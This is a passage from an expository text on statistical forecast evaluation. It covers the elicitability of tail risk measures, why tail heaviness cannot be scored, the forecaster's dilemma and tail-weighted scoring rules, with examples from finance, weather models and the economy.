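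Fissler and Hoga therefore designed a "one and a half"-sided statistical test. Its null hypothesis combines equal expected scores for VaR with a one-sided statement about the systemic part. A rejection can result from unequal VaR forecasts, so it does not by itself show that one systemic forecast is better. They applied their tests to daily losses on the German DAX 30 index, with the US S&P 500 as the reference. They modeled the dependence between the indices first with a Gaussian copula and then with a t-copula, which makes joint extremes more likely. The t-copula produced better systemic forecasts, with p-values close to 3%.

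The same method works for dividing a bank's ES among its business lines. A business line's ES contribution is its average loss on days when the bank's total loss is in its tail. If a bank has two lines that lose an average of 70 and 25 on those days, their contributions add up to the total ES of 95. Each contribution is an MES with the total loss as the reference, so reporting VaR alongside it does not make it elicitable in the ordinary sense either.

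Koike, Chen and Lin (2024), in *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall*, first score the VaR of the total, then add up the errors in all the contributions on days when the total exceeds that VaR. For d business lines, the forecaster reports d + 1 numbers. They note that two sets of contributions are comparable only if the VaR forecasts are equally accurate. Their forecasting method makes this condition easy to meet because it models the VaR and ES of the total first and each line's share of ES separately, so different models of the shares can use the same VaR forecasts.

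### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

A 90% prediction interval can be equal-tailed, running from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, or the shortest interval that contains at least 90% of the probability. For an exponential loss with mean 100, the equal-tailed interval runs from 5 to 300 and the shortest from 0 to 230. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because its endpoints are quantiles.

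The shortest interval is not elicitable in general. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. The shortest 90% interval is then the single point 0. If the probability of 0 is any lower, the shortest interval runs from 0 to 10, and under a strictly consistent score it must do better in expectation than the point 0. As with the largest possible loss, the contradiction appears in the limit. When the probability of 0 rises to 0.9, the longer interval still scores at least as well as the point, but strict consistency requires the point to score better. No score can therefore elicit shortest intervals in a class that contains these distributions.

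A forecaster can instead report the interval of fixed width that captures the most probability. A penalty of 1 for each miss elicits this interval, as explained for the mode. The probability it captures is one minus the lowest expected score, so the forecaster can report this probability too. However, Frongillo and Kash cite a result that neither the interval nor its probability has finite complexity among identifiable reports, and they suggest that the score will be hard to optimise.

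### Scores that use several outcomes

With several independent outcomes from the same distribution, a forecaster may need to report fewer numbers. The variance is the expected value of (y₁ − y₂)²/2, where y₁ and y₂ are independent draws, so squared error with this quantity as the outcome elicits the variance on its own. Similarly, ten draws are enough to score a forecast of their expected maximum, which is 90.9 for the uniform loss.

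*Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) applies this idea to inequality. The Gini deviation is half the expected difference between two randomly chosen incomes. The nth-order version is the expected range of n incomes divided by n, which is more sensitive to the extremes when n is large. Each version is elicitable from n independent draws, and so is the corresponding Gini coefficient, which is the deviation divided by the mean. Since 2010 the ordinary Gini coefficients of wealth in China, Canada and the United Kingdom have been similar, while China's tenth-order coefficient has risen above those of the other two countries.

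Household data can supply such draws, because a survey can sample many households in the same year. A daily risk forecast has only one outcome, and the next day's loss usually comes from a different distribution. Suppose two successive losses each have variance 833, but their means are 50 and 70. The expected value of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is then 1,033, because it includes half the squared difference between the means. A forecaster who correctly reports 833 would have a worse expected score than one who reports 1,033. Successive days can serve as repeated draws only if the distribution is stable, and forecasts are often needed because the distribution changes.

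The table lists the measures in this section and what a forecaster must report alongside each one. A "no" applies to broad classes of distributions.

| Measure | Elicitable alone? | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral risk measure with k levels | No | VaR at each of the k levels |
| Variantile | No | The expectile at the same level |
| Range value-at-risk | No | VaR at both levels |
| Tail expectile | No | VaR |
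| Variance of the tail | No | VaR and ES |
| Λ-quantile | Yes, if F crosses Λ only once | Nothing |
| Fourth central moment | No | The first three moments |
| CoVaR or MES | No | VaR of the reference loss, and a two-part score |
| CoES | No | VaR of the reference loss, CoVaR, and a two-part score |
| ES contributions | No | VaR of the total loss, and a two-part score |
| Equal-tailed interval | Yes | Nothing |
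| Shortest interval | No | No simple addition; an equal-tailed interval can replace it |
| nth-order Gini deviation | No | Further independent outcomes, n in total |

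## Can any score tell how heavy a tail is?

Many tail measures can be scored if forecasters report extra numbers alongside them, but the heaviness of the tail cannot. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved that no finite list of well-behaved numbers makes tail heaviness scorable, and that forecasting the whole distribution does not solve the problem either.

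The usual measure of heaviness is the extreme value index, γ. A loss has index γ if its probability of exceeding x falls roughly like x^(−1/γ) for large x. A tail that falls like x⁻² has index 0.5, and one that falls like x⁻¹ has index 1 and is so heavy that the mean is infinite. The exponential and normal distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power of x, have index 0, and the uniform loss between 0 and 100 has index −1. The general definition is that the distribution function of the largest of n losses, suitably rescaled, approaches exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)) as n grows.

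### The tail of a mixture

Suppose one loss exceeds x with probability x⁻² and another with probability x⁻⁴, so their indices are 0.5 and 0.25. If we draw from the first with probability λ, the mixture exceeds x with probability λx⁻² + (1 − λ)x⁻⁴. For large enough x the second term is negligible, so the mixture has index 0.5 however small λ is.

A max-functional is a functional whose value for a mixture is the larger of its values for the two components. One example is the upper endpoint, the lowest level that losses never exceed. It is 100 for the uniform loss and 1,000 for the altered loss, so it is 1,000 for every mixture of the two. The extreme value index is also a max-functional, at least among heavy-tailed losses. For losses with negative indices and the same upper endpoint, a mixture has the smaller of the two indices, and similar results hold.

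The coefficient of tail dependence, η, measures how often two losses are extreme together. If the probability that each loss exceeds x falls like x^(−α), the probability that both do falls like x^(−α/η). With α = 2, the joint probability is x⁻⁴ for independent losses, so η is 1/2, and x⁻² for identical losses, so η is 1. If the losses are identical with probability 0.01 and otherwise independent, the joint probability is 0.01x⁻² + 0.99x⁻⁴, and η is again 1 because the first term dominates for large x.

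A different measure of heaviness would have the same problem. One tail is heavier than another if it extends further, or if the other tail's probability becomes negligible relative to it far enough out. A mixture's tail is eventually within a constant factor of its heavier component's tail. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that a functional is a max-functional if it ranks tails this way and gives equal values when neither tail is heavier.

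### Why max-functionals are not elicitable

A max-functional assigns a mixture of two distributions the larger of their two values. If both values are t, the mixture's value is also t, so max-functionals have convex level sets. As with the mode, we therefore need another argument to show that they have no strictly consistent score.

Suppose a functional has the value x₀ for F₀ and a different value x₁ for F₁, and that its value for every mixture F_λ is one of these two. Suppose also that it has a strictly consistent score S. Consider the difference between the expected scores of the two reports,

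D(λ) = S̄(x₀, F_λ) − S̄(x₁, F_λ).

D is negative at λ = 0, where the correct report is x₀, and positive at λ = 1, where the correct report is x₁. Expected scores change linearly as we mix distributions, so D must be zero at some λ in between. The two reports have equal expected scores for that mixture. But one of them is correct, and strict consistency requires it to score better, so the score S cannot exist.

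For example, suppose a score favours the report 0 over 0.5 by 2 for an exponential loss, whose index is 0, and favours 0.5 over 0 by 1 for a loss with index 0.5. For a mixture of the two losses, the reports tie when the heavier loss has weight 2/3. At any smaller positive weight, the report 0 scores better, although the mixture's index is 0.5.

The proof assumes nothing about the smoothness of the score, whereas Bellini and Bignozzi's earlier proof for the upper endpoint did. It also shows that no score can elicit the correct label if a class of distributions contains all mixtures of its members and each member has either a "heavy" or a "light" tail. The proof does not rule out eliciting the mode of a discrete outcome, but only because the mode is not unique for the mixture at which two reports tie.

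### Why more numbers do not help

Expected shortfall (ES) becomes scorable once we fix the value-at-risk (VaR), but fixing other numbers does not make a max-functional scorable. Suppose the forecaster also reports an elicitable vector R. If two distributions have the same R but different extreme value indices, all their mixtures have that R too, and the argument above applies to these mixtures. We could avoid this problem only if R determined the index completely.

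Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no vector of k numbers can do this if it meets three conditions:

- Each number is elicitable on its own.
- The numbers change continuously as one distribution gradually replaces another in a mixture.
- The set of possible reports contains a k-dimensional box, so the numbers can vary independently within some range.

To see why, suppose we fix all the numbers but one inside the box and choose two distributions at opposite ends of the remaining number's range. As we mix them, the other numbers stay fixed because each has convex level sets, and the remaining number takes every value in between. All these mixtures have the same index. Repeating this for each number shows that the index has the same value, C, everywhere inside the box.

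If we mix a small enough amount of any other distribution into one whose report is inside the box, the report stays inside, so the mixture's index is C. But that index is also the larger of C and the other distribution's index, so no distribution in the class can have an index above C. This is impossible if the class contains arbitrarily heavy tails.

The index has infinite elicitation complexity, in the terms of the previous section. The coefficient of tail dependence does have a largest value, 1, so its proof needs the stronger condition that the set of possible reports is open. The requirement that each number be elicitable on its own excludes vectors such as (VaR, ES). Brehmer and Strokorb expected that more technical arguments could relax this requirement, but did not pursue them.

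### Forecasts of the whole distribution

A forecaster who reports a whole distribution also indirectly reports its extreme value index. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true distribution gets the best expected score, but a forecast with the wrong index can score almost as well.

Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and F_λ = λH + (1 − λ)G the forecast. If outcomes came from F_λ, a proper rule would score F_λ at least as well as G:

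(1 − λ) S̄(F_λ, G) + λ S̄(F_λ, H) ≤ (1 − λ) S̄(G, G) + λ S̄(G, H).

Propriety also means that S̄(F_λ, H) is at least S̄(H, H). Substituting and rearranging gives

S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S̄(G, H) − S̄(H, H)].

The left side is the forecaster's expected loss, the amount by which her expected score is worse than the truth's. The expression in brackets does not depend on λ. If it is finite, the loss approaches zero as λ does, while the index of F_λ stays equal to H's. So for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, and every margin ε, some forecast with a heavier tail has an expected score within ε of the truth's. The class of distributions only has to contain all mixtures of its members and at least one distribution with a heavier tail than the truth.

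### An exponential loss with a trace of Pareto

Suppose losses are exponential with mean 1. A forecaster reports a mixture with weight 0.999 on this distribution and 0.001 on a Pareto distribution, under which a loss exceeds x with probability x⁻² for x ≥ 1. Her forecast has an extreme value index of 0.5 instead of the true value of 0. The true probability of a loss above 20 is about 2 in a billion, but she puts it at 2.5 in a million, about 1,200 times as high.

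The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The expected loss from forecasting density f when the true density is g is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(g/f) under g. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) uses this to interpret the score as a measure of distance from the truth. Here f is never below 0.999g, so the expected loss is at most −log 0.999, or about 0.001. This limit would hold for any distribution in place of the Pareto. Numerical integration gives an actual expected loss of about 0.000006.

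The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, as the integral over x of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})². According to *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013), the expected CRPS of a forecast exceeds that of the true distribution by the integrated squared difference between their distribution functions. In the example, the two functions differ by 0.001 times the difference between the Pareto and the exponential. The integrated squared difference between the Pareto and the exponential is 0.27, and squaring the 0.001 scales this down to a millionth, so the forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.50000027, compared with 0.5 for the truth.

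Understating the tail also leads to only a small loss. If the true distribution is the mixture and the forecaster reports the plain exponential, her expected CRPS loss is the same as before, and her expected logarithmic loss is about 0.00006. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scoring rules to evaluate machine-learning forecasts, notes that forecasts with similar expected scores need not have similar tails.

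### Earlier results for the CRPS

In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (2019), Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues had already shown that the CRPS has this weakness, even in versions that give more weight to high thresholds. They keep the true distribution up to a level u and replace everything beyond it with a lighter tail. For the unweighted CRPS, this replacement increases the expected loss by at most twice the squared probability of exceeding u, multiplied by the average excess over u. If the true distribution is exponential and u = 10, this bound is about 4 billionths. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that all proper scoring rules have this weakness.

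Taillardat and colleagues also showed that two forecasts can have equal scores but opposite errors. They consider a Pareto-type loss and a forecast that multiplies both its scale and its extreme value index by a factor a. Suppose the true scale is 1 and the true index is 0.1. By their formula, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.585, while forecasts with a = 0.5 and a = 1.63 both score about 0.678. The first puts the 99.9% quantile at 4.1 and the second at about 21, while the true value is 10. We can tell from the scores that both forecasts are worse than the truth, but not which one has too light a tail.

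### Several scoring rules at once

A forecast that is close to the truth under one rule may be far from it under another. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using many rules to catch every wrong tail still does not give a useful ranking. Suppose that, for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth G, the largest expected loss across a collection of proper rules is above some fixed positive margin. Then for every such heavier-tailed distribution H, the collection also contains rules under which reporting G when H is true has an arbitrarily large expected loss.

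The proof uses the inequality above. If the mixture F_λ must lose at least ε under some rule, the expression in brackets for that rule is at least ε(1 − λ)/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

The CRPS multiplied by every positive constant is a simple example of such a collection. The loss of any wrong forecast, however good, grows without limit as the constant grows, so the largest loss can only distinguish a perfect forecast from all others. Allen and colleagues see no benefit in scoring rules that can only show whether the tail is right or wrong, since the main advantage of scoring rules is that they can rank imperfect forecasts. They propose checking the calibration of the tail instead.

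### High quantiles and expected shortfall

As Brehmer and Strokorb note, users of tail forecasts usually need the extreme value index only to extrapolate from fairly large observed losses to a high quantile or an ES, and these remain scorable. For a fixed tail probability τ, the VaR and ES of the forecast approach their true values as the weight of the Pareto component shrinks. The table compares them for a weight of 0.001.

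| τ | True VaR | Forecast VaR | True ES | Forecast ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.93 | 7.91 | 8.05 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 14.8 | 63.2 |

A bank that needs the VaR or ES at τ = 0.1 loses almost nothing by using this forecast, so the forecast should score almost as well as the true distribution. At τ = 0.000001 the forecast is badly wrong, and the expected pinball score for that quantile more than doubles, from 0.0000138 to 0.0000306.

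The index can also be a poor guide to the size of losses. The uniform loss and the altered loss both have index −1, but their ES values at τ = 0.1 are 95 and 545.

This reply is weaker when forecasters extrapolate beyond their data. The two distributions in the table have almost the same VaR at τ = 0.001, but their VaRs at one in a million differ by a factor of more than two. A good score at the first level is therefore little evidence of a good forecast at the second. Someone who needs the more extreme quantile but has too few outcomes to score it has to rely on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

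### Estimating the index from data

We can still learn about tails despite Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem. Under a strictly proper rule, any single wrong forecast has a higher expected loss than the true distribution, so a long enough record will show that it is wrong. But this difference can be arbitrarily small among forecasts with heavier tails, so we cannot say in advance how long a record is enough for all of them.

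Elicitability does not guarantee that we can estimate a functional from data. The mean is elicitable, but *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) cites a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage that no sample, however large, allows informative inference about the mean without further assumptions, such as a limit on how heavy the tails are. A sample can easily miss a huge loss that is very unlikely but still noticeably raises the mean loss.

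But we can estimate the extreme value index if we assume enough about the tail. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, consider tails that approach a power law at a speed described by a number β. If β is known, the best possible estimation error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+1)) as the number of outcomes n grows. With β = 1, halving the error takes eight times as much data. If β is unknown, the error shrinks only slightly more slowly.

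Assumptions about the tail can even make the index elicitable. If a loss Y exceeds t with probability exactly t^(−1/γ) for all t ≥ 1, then γ is the mean of log Y. For this class of distributions, the squared error (x − log y)² is therefore strictly consistent for γ, where x is the forecast and y is the observed loss. The impossibility proof does not apply because a mixture of two such distributions with different γ is not in the class.

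Real losses usually follow a power law only far out in the tail, if at all. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, therefore score only the largest losses. They take the k largest of n outcomes, divide each by the next largest, and score the resulting ratios against the Pareto distribution that each forecast implies in the limit. For a ratio z and a forecast index γ, the logarithmic penalty is

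log γ + (1 + 1/γ) log z.

The average penalty is lowest when γ equals the average of log z. This average is the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate the index of a heavy tail.

For identically distributed, heavy-tailed losses, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger show that the average penalty approaches its expected value under the limiting Pareto distribution as n and k grow and k/n shrinks. The threshold must rise with the sample because losses above a fixed threshold may not follow the power law. Choosing k involves a trade-off that *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes for machine learning in general. Too small a k leaves too little data to learn from, while too large a k brings in outcomes that do not reflect the limiting tail.

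In simulations, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger compared candidate indices of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 when the true value was 1. With 1,000 outcomes, the method did not reliably choose the correct value. With 100,000 outcomes from a Fréchet distribution, it chose correctly in all 100 samples at every threshold they tried. For a Burr distribution, it was reliable only at high thresholds. They also applied the method to 1,340 car-injury claims, where indices of 0.8 and 1 scored almost equally well, so the method could not distinguish a tail with a finite mean from one with an infinite mean.

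Even 100,000 outcomes can be far too few to show how heavy a tail is. Suppose losses follow the exponential–Pareto mixture, with index 0.5. The Pareto component accounts for most of the tail only above about 12, and a sample of 100,000 would contain on average one or two losses that large. The Hill estimate from the 50 largest losses would typically be around 0.13.

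## What goes wrong when forecasters are judged only on extreme outcomes?

Someone who cares about large losses may want to score forecasts only on the days when a large loss occurred. People often judge forecasters this way after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that a forecaster scored only on extreme outcomes does well by always predicting a calamity. The paper's title is the name for this problem, in which exaggerators look better than honest forecasters on the extreme cases.

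### Why exaggeration wins

The dilemma follows from a theorem of Gneiting about outcome-weighted scores, which multiply a score S(x, y) by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the outcome has density f, then

E[w(Y) S(x, Y)] = ∫ S(x, y) w(y) f(y) dy.

Up to a constant factor, the right side is the expected value of S when the outcome has density proportional to w(y)f(y). So if S is strictly consistent for a functional, the weighted score is strictly consistent for the same functional of the reweighted distribution.

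Scoring only losses above 90 means setting w to 1 above 90 and to 0 elsewhere. The ranking is the same whether the other days are left out of the average or given a score of zero, because leaving them out multiplies every forecaster's average by the same number. For the uniform loss between 0 and 100, the reweighted distribution is uniform between 90 and 100, so the best mean forecast moves from 50 to 95 and the best forecast of the 90% quantile from 90 to 99. On the selected days, the correct mean of 50 has an expected squared error of 2,033, compared with 8.3 for a forecast of 95. The correct quantile of 90 has an expected pinball score of 4.5, ten times the score for a forecast of 99.

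The report of 95 is the correct value for the mean of losses above 90, which is the expected shortfall at τ = 0.1, but the forecaster was asked for the mean of all losses. A forecaster who reports a whole distribution faces the same incentive. Under an outcome-weighted proper scoring rule, her best report is the uniform distribution between 90 and 100, which gives zero probability to the losses that occur on nine days out of ten.

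### A simulation with a perfect forecaster

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes. For each one, they drew a signal μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster does not know μ and always reports a standard normal distribution, which is correct on average. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average scores on all outcomes and on the top 5%, those above 1.64.

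| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst scores overall but the best scores on extreme outcomes. The same reversal occurs under absolute error and the logarithmic score.

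This happens because an extreme outcome is usually part signal and part bad luck, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecasts average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's average 3.17, or 1.17 too high. If the signal explained more of the outcome, the perfect forecaster would beat the extremist on extreme outcomes too. With a variance of 0.1 around the signal instead of 2/3, her forecasts would average 1.8 when the outcome is 2. The dilemma is therefore most serious for things that are hard to predict, such as recessions and earthquakes.

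### US growth and inflation

The same paper compares four models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. An autoregression forecasts each variable from its own past. A vector autoregression forecasts growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Each comes in two versions, one with constant parameters and one in which the parameters and volatility change over time. The table gives the average CRPS one quarter ahead for all 106 quarters and for roughly the worst tenth, when growth was below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%.

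| Model | Growth, all | Growth, worst tenth | Inflation, all | Inflation, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, constant | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Autoregression, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Vector autoregression, constant | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Vector autoregression, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

Across all quarters, the autoregression with changing parameters is best for both variables. On the worst tenth, a model with constant parameters beats it each time. Since the worst tenth is only about eleven quarters, chance may explain part of the reversal. But on the restricted scores, all four models also appear to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe. Lerch and colleagues also used a valid score that emphasises the same extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS described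 below. On that score, the autoregression with changing parameters was again best or tied for best in every comparison.

### Which cases can we select?

We can safely choose which cases to score using anything known before the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's distribution F is correct given all she knows, and we score only the days that follow a turbulent day. The outcomes on those days still follow F, so reporting F is still her best choice. But if we score only the days with extreme outcomes, those outcomes follow F restricted to the extremes, and reporting F is no longer her best choice.

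Selecting cases by the forecast is also a way to check a single forecaster. In the simulation, outcomes average 3 when the perfect forecaster reports a mean of 3, but only 0.5 when the extremist does, which makes her bias obvious.

Forecasters in a contest can exploit a selection rule that depends on their own reports. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems, A and B, by squared error on hours of heavy rain. Suppose the agency scores an hour only if either system forecasts at least 20 mm. If A forecasts 5 mm and B expects 15 mm, the hour isn't scored if B reports honestly. By reporting 20 mm instead, B gets the hour scored and expects to beat A, because 20 is closer to 15 than 5 is. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B has no reason to misreport, but A can avoid the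 comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. A safe rule uses information available in advance that neither competitor controls, such as the season or a third system's forecast.

### Scoring rules that concentrate on the tail

Selecting by season does not help someone who wants to know which forecast describes large losses best. For that purpose, Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, give a general construction. Since an outcome-weighted score rewards a reweighted distribution, the scorer can do the reweighting. Given a forecast density f, she calculates

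f_w(y) = w(y) f(y) / ∫ w(z) f(z) dz

and applies the penalty w(y) S(f_w, y), where S is any proper scoring rule. The forecaster now has no reason to exaggerate, because an honest report becomes the best possible one after reweighting. With the logarithmic score, this gives the conditional likelihood score that Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011.

The reweighting removes any information about how much probability the forecast puts in the tail. A forecaster who claims that losses exceed 90 half the time gets the same score as one who correctly says a tenth of the time, if they agree about the shape of the tail. Holzmann and Klar's remedy is to add a proper score for the probability of landing in the region. If we use the logarithmic score for both parts, the sum is the censored likelihood score, also due to Diks and colleagues:

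CSL(f, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z) f(z) dz).

When w is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the penalty is −log f(y) for an outcome y above r and −log F(r) for any other outcome. All outcomes below r are treated the same, as "not in the tail".

According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026), de Punder and colleagues merge all outcomes outside the region of interest into a single outcome, in both the forecast and the observation. They can then apply any proper score, not only the logarithmic score.

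The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in 2011, is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The weight w picks out or emphasises the region of interest, and without it this is the ordinary CRPS. A wrong forecast again raises the expected loss by the integrated squared difference between the forecast and true distributions, now weighted by w, so the score is still proper.

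We can compare these scores on four forecasts of the uniform loss:

- The true distribution.
- An alarmist forecast, with probability 0.5 spread evenly between 90 and 100 and the rest spread evenly below 90.
- A stretched forecast, which is correct below 90 but spreads the top tenth of the probability between 90 and 1,000.
- A lopsided forecast, which is correct above 90 but puts all the remaining probability between 80 and 90.

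| Forecast | Log score, losses above 90 only | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood | twCRPS above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.61 | 0.230 | 0.555 | 0.467 |
| Alarmist | 3.00 | 0.230 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Stretched | 9.12 | 0.681 | 1.006 | 3.434 |
| Lopsided | 4.61 | 0.230 | 0.555 | 0.467 |

These are expected scores. The alarmist wins in the first column, ties for first under the conditional likelihood, and loses to the truth under the other two scores. None of the scores depends on how probability is distributed below 90, so none penalises the lopsided forecast and none is strictly proper in the ordinary sense.

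Holzmann and Klar therefore define a weaker property. A score is strictly locally proper if it depends only on the forecast density where w is positive and its expected value is lowest only when that density is correct there. The censored likelihood has this property, but the conditional likelihood does not. The threshold-weighted CRPS has it when the region is everything above a threshold. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that for a bounded region, such as losses between 90 and 95, this score also depends on the forecast outside the region. It changes with how the forecast divides the remaining probability between smaller and larger losses.

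All three scores become strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere, for instance if it rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold. The lopsided forecast would then score worse than the true distribution, though perhaps only slightly. The limit on all proper scoring rules still applies, so forecasts with the wrong tail heaviness can score almost as well as the true distribution.

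### Is the extra weight worth it?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores bring much benefit. By a classical result in statistics, the ordinary logarithmic score is the best basis for telling two forecasts apart when one of them is exactly right. The researchers also found that a very high threshold favours forecasts with light tails. If no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to exceeding it, and the forecaster who gave the lowest probability scores best. Suppose the threshold is 99 and a forecaster puts the chance of a larger loss at 0.001 instead of the true 0.01. There is a 61% chance that no loss in 50 days exceeds 99, and she then gets a better censored likelihood score than someone who reports the true probability.

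Holzmann and Klar reply that weighted scores are for users who care only about large losses and want to ignore a forecast's faults elsewhere, which an unweighted score cannot do. Their study of Deutsche Bank shares supports them. They compared two forecasting models over 1,525 days, one with symmetric daily shocks and one with skewed shocks. The models' unweighted scores did not differ significantly. Under the censored likelihood, the skewed model scored significantly better for returns below −1%, while the symmetric model scored better for positive returns, though that difference fell just short of the usual 5% significance level. Over the whole distribution, these advantages roughly cancelled out.

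Both arguments seem right to me only if the threshold is moderate, because a weighted score needs some outcomes in the region it emphasises.

### Point forecasts that concentrate on the tail

In 2017 Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to put similar emphasis on extremes when forecasters report a single number. Taggart found one by choosing among the valid scores for each functional. Every consistent score for a quantile contains an increasing function g, and if g is flat below r, the score ignores differences there. With g(x) = max(x, r), the quantile score becomes

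S(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − (1 − τ)) (max(x, r) − max(y, r)).

For the mean, Taggart replaces the convex function x² in squared error by the square of (x − r)₊, the amount by which x exceeds r. This gives

S(x, y) = (y − r)₊² − (x − r)₊² − 2(x − r)₊(y − x).

The score is zero if forecast and outcome are both below r, and equals the squared error if both are above it. A matching score covers the region below r, and the two scores add up to the ordinary squared error.

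With r = 90, the report of 95 that won on the selected days has an expected score of 428, compared with 3.3 for the true mean of 50. But every other report up to the threshold of 90 also has an expected score of 3.3, so the score is consistent but not strictly consistent. Taggart restores strict consistency by using a weight that is positive everywhere, as is done when scoring whole distributions.

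Splitting a score this way can reveal differences that don't show in the total. In one of Taggart's simulations, two systems had almost equal mean squared errors over 10,000 cases, 4.14 and 4.02. The first system scored 3.53 above a threshold of 10 and 0.61 below it, while the second scored 1.36 above and 2.65 below.

Taggart also interprets these scores in terms of decisions by many users, each of whom acts if the forecast exceeds a personal threshold. A user regrets the decision if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of that threshold. An ordinary consistent score averages this regret over all users, and a tail-focused score averages it over users with high thresholds.

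### Do AI models forecast extreme weather worse?

The dilemma has affected recent comparisons of weather models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) scored only the cases in which a record occurred, and concluded that physics-based models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with several scores. It used forecasts for 2022 from HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, and from three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. A record was a value more extreme than any observed at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

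HRES was generally best for all three kinds of record, up to ten days ahead, when only observed records were scored. Under Taggart's tail-focused squared error, which uses every case, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. The counts for heat records explain much of this reversal.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms among forecast records | Records forecast per record observed |
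|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES forecasts too many heat records and the AI models forecast too few. Scoring only observed records ignores false alarms, which make up 86% of HRES's tail-focused score for heat.

Taggart's score avoids the dilemma, but it does not show which model is better. It rewards forecasts of the mean, which AI models trained on squared error learn to produce, whereas HRES produces one possible course of the weather. It also penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40°C, forecasting 38°C when the temperature reaches 42°C gives a penalty of 4, while forecasting 42°C when it reaches only 38°C gives a penalty of 12. A city that would rather have three false alarms than miss one heatwave should not use this score to choose a model.

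Biegert and colleagues also used a score from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). It converts each model's forecasts into probability distributions, using the outcomes that followed them, and then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS to all cases, including those without an extreme event. It therefore avoids the dilemma too, and it does not favour models trained on squared error. Under this score, HRES no longer had a consistent lead, and Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium to long lead times. But the score measures only potential skill, because the conversion corrects any consistent bias. A model that was always three degrees too cool would get the same score as an otherwise identical model without that bias, though anyone who used its raw forecasts would miss heatwaves.

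The models seem to contain similar information about extremes and to differ mainly in calibration. The finding that physics-based models forecast records better thus depends on a score that ignores false alarms.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) also uses the threshold-weighted CRPS to avoid the forecaster's dilemma when comparing an AI model with a high-resolution physics-based one.

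### Checking the calibration of the tail

A score can rank two forecasts without showing whether either one's tail is reliable. Allen and colleagues check tail reliability directly by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold t as often as the forecasts imply and, when they do, whether they exceed it by as much.

For the question about frequency, they divide the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understate the risk. For the question about size, they calculate

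Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

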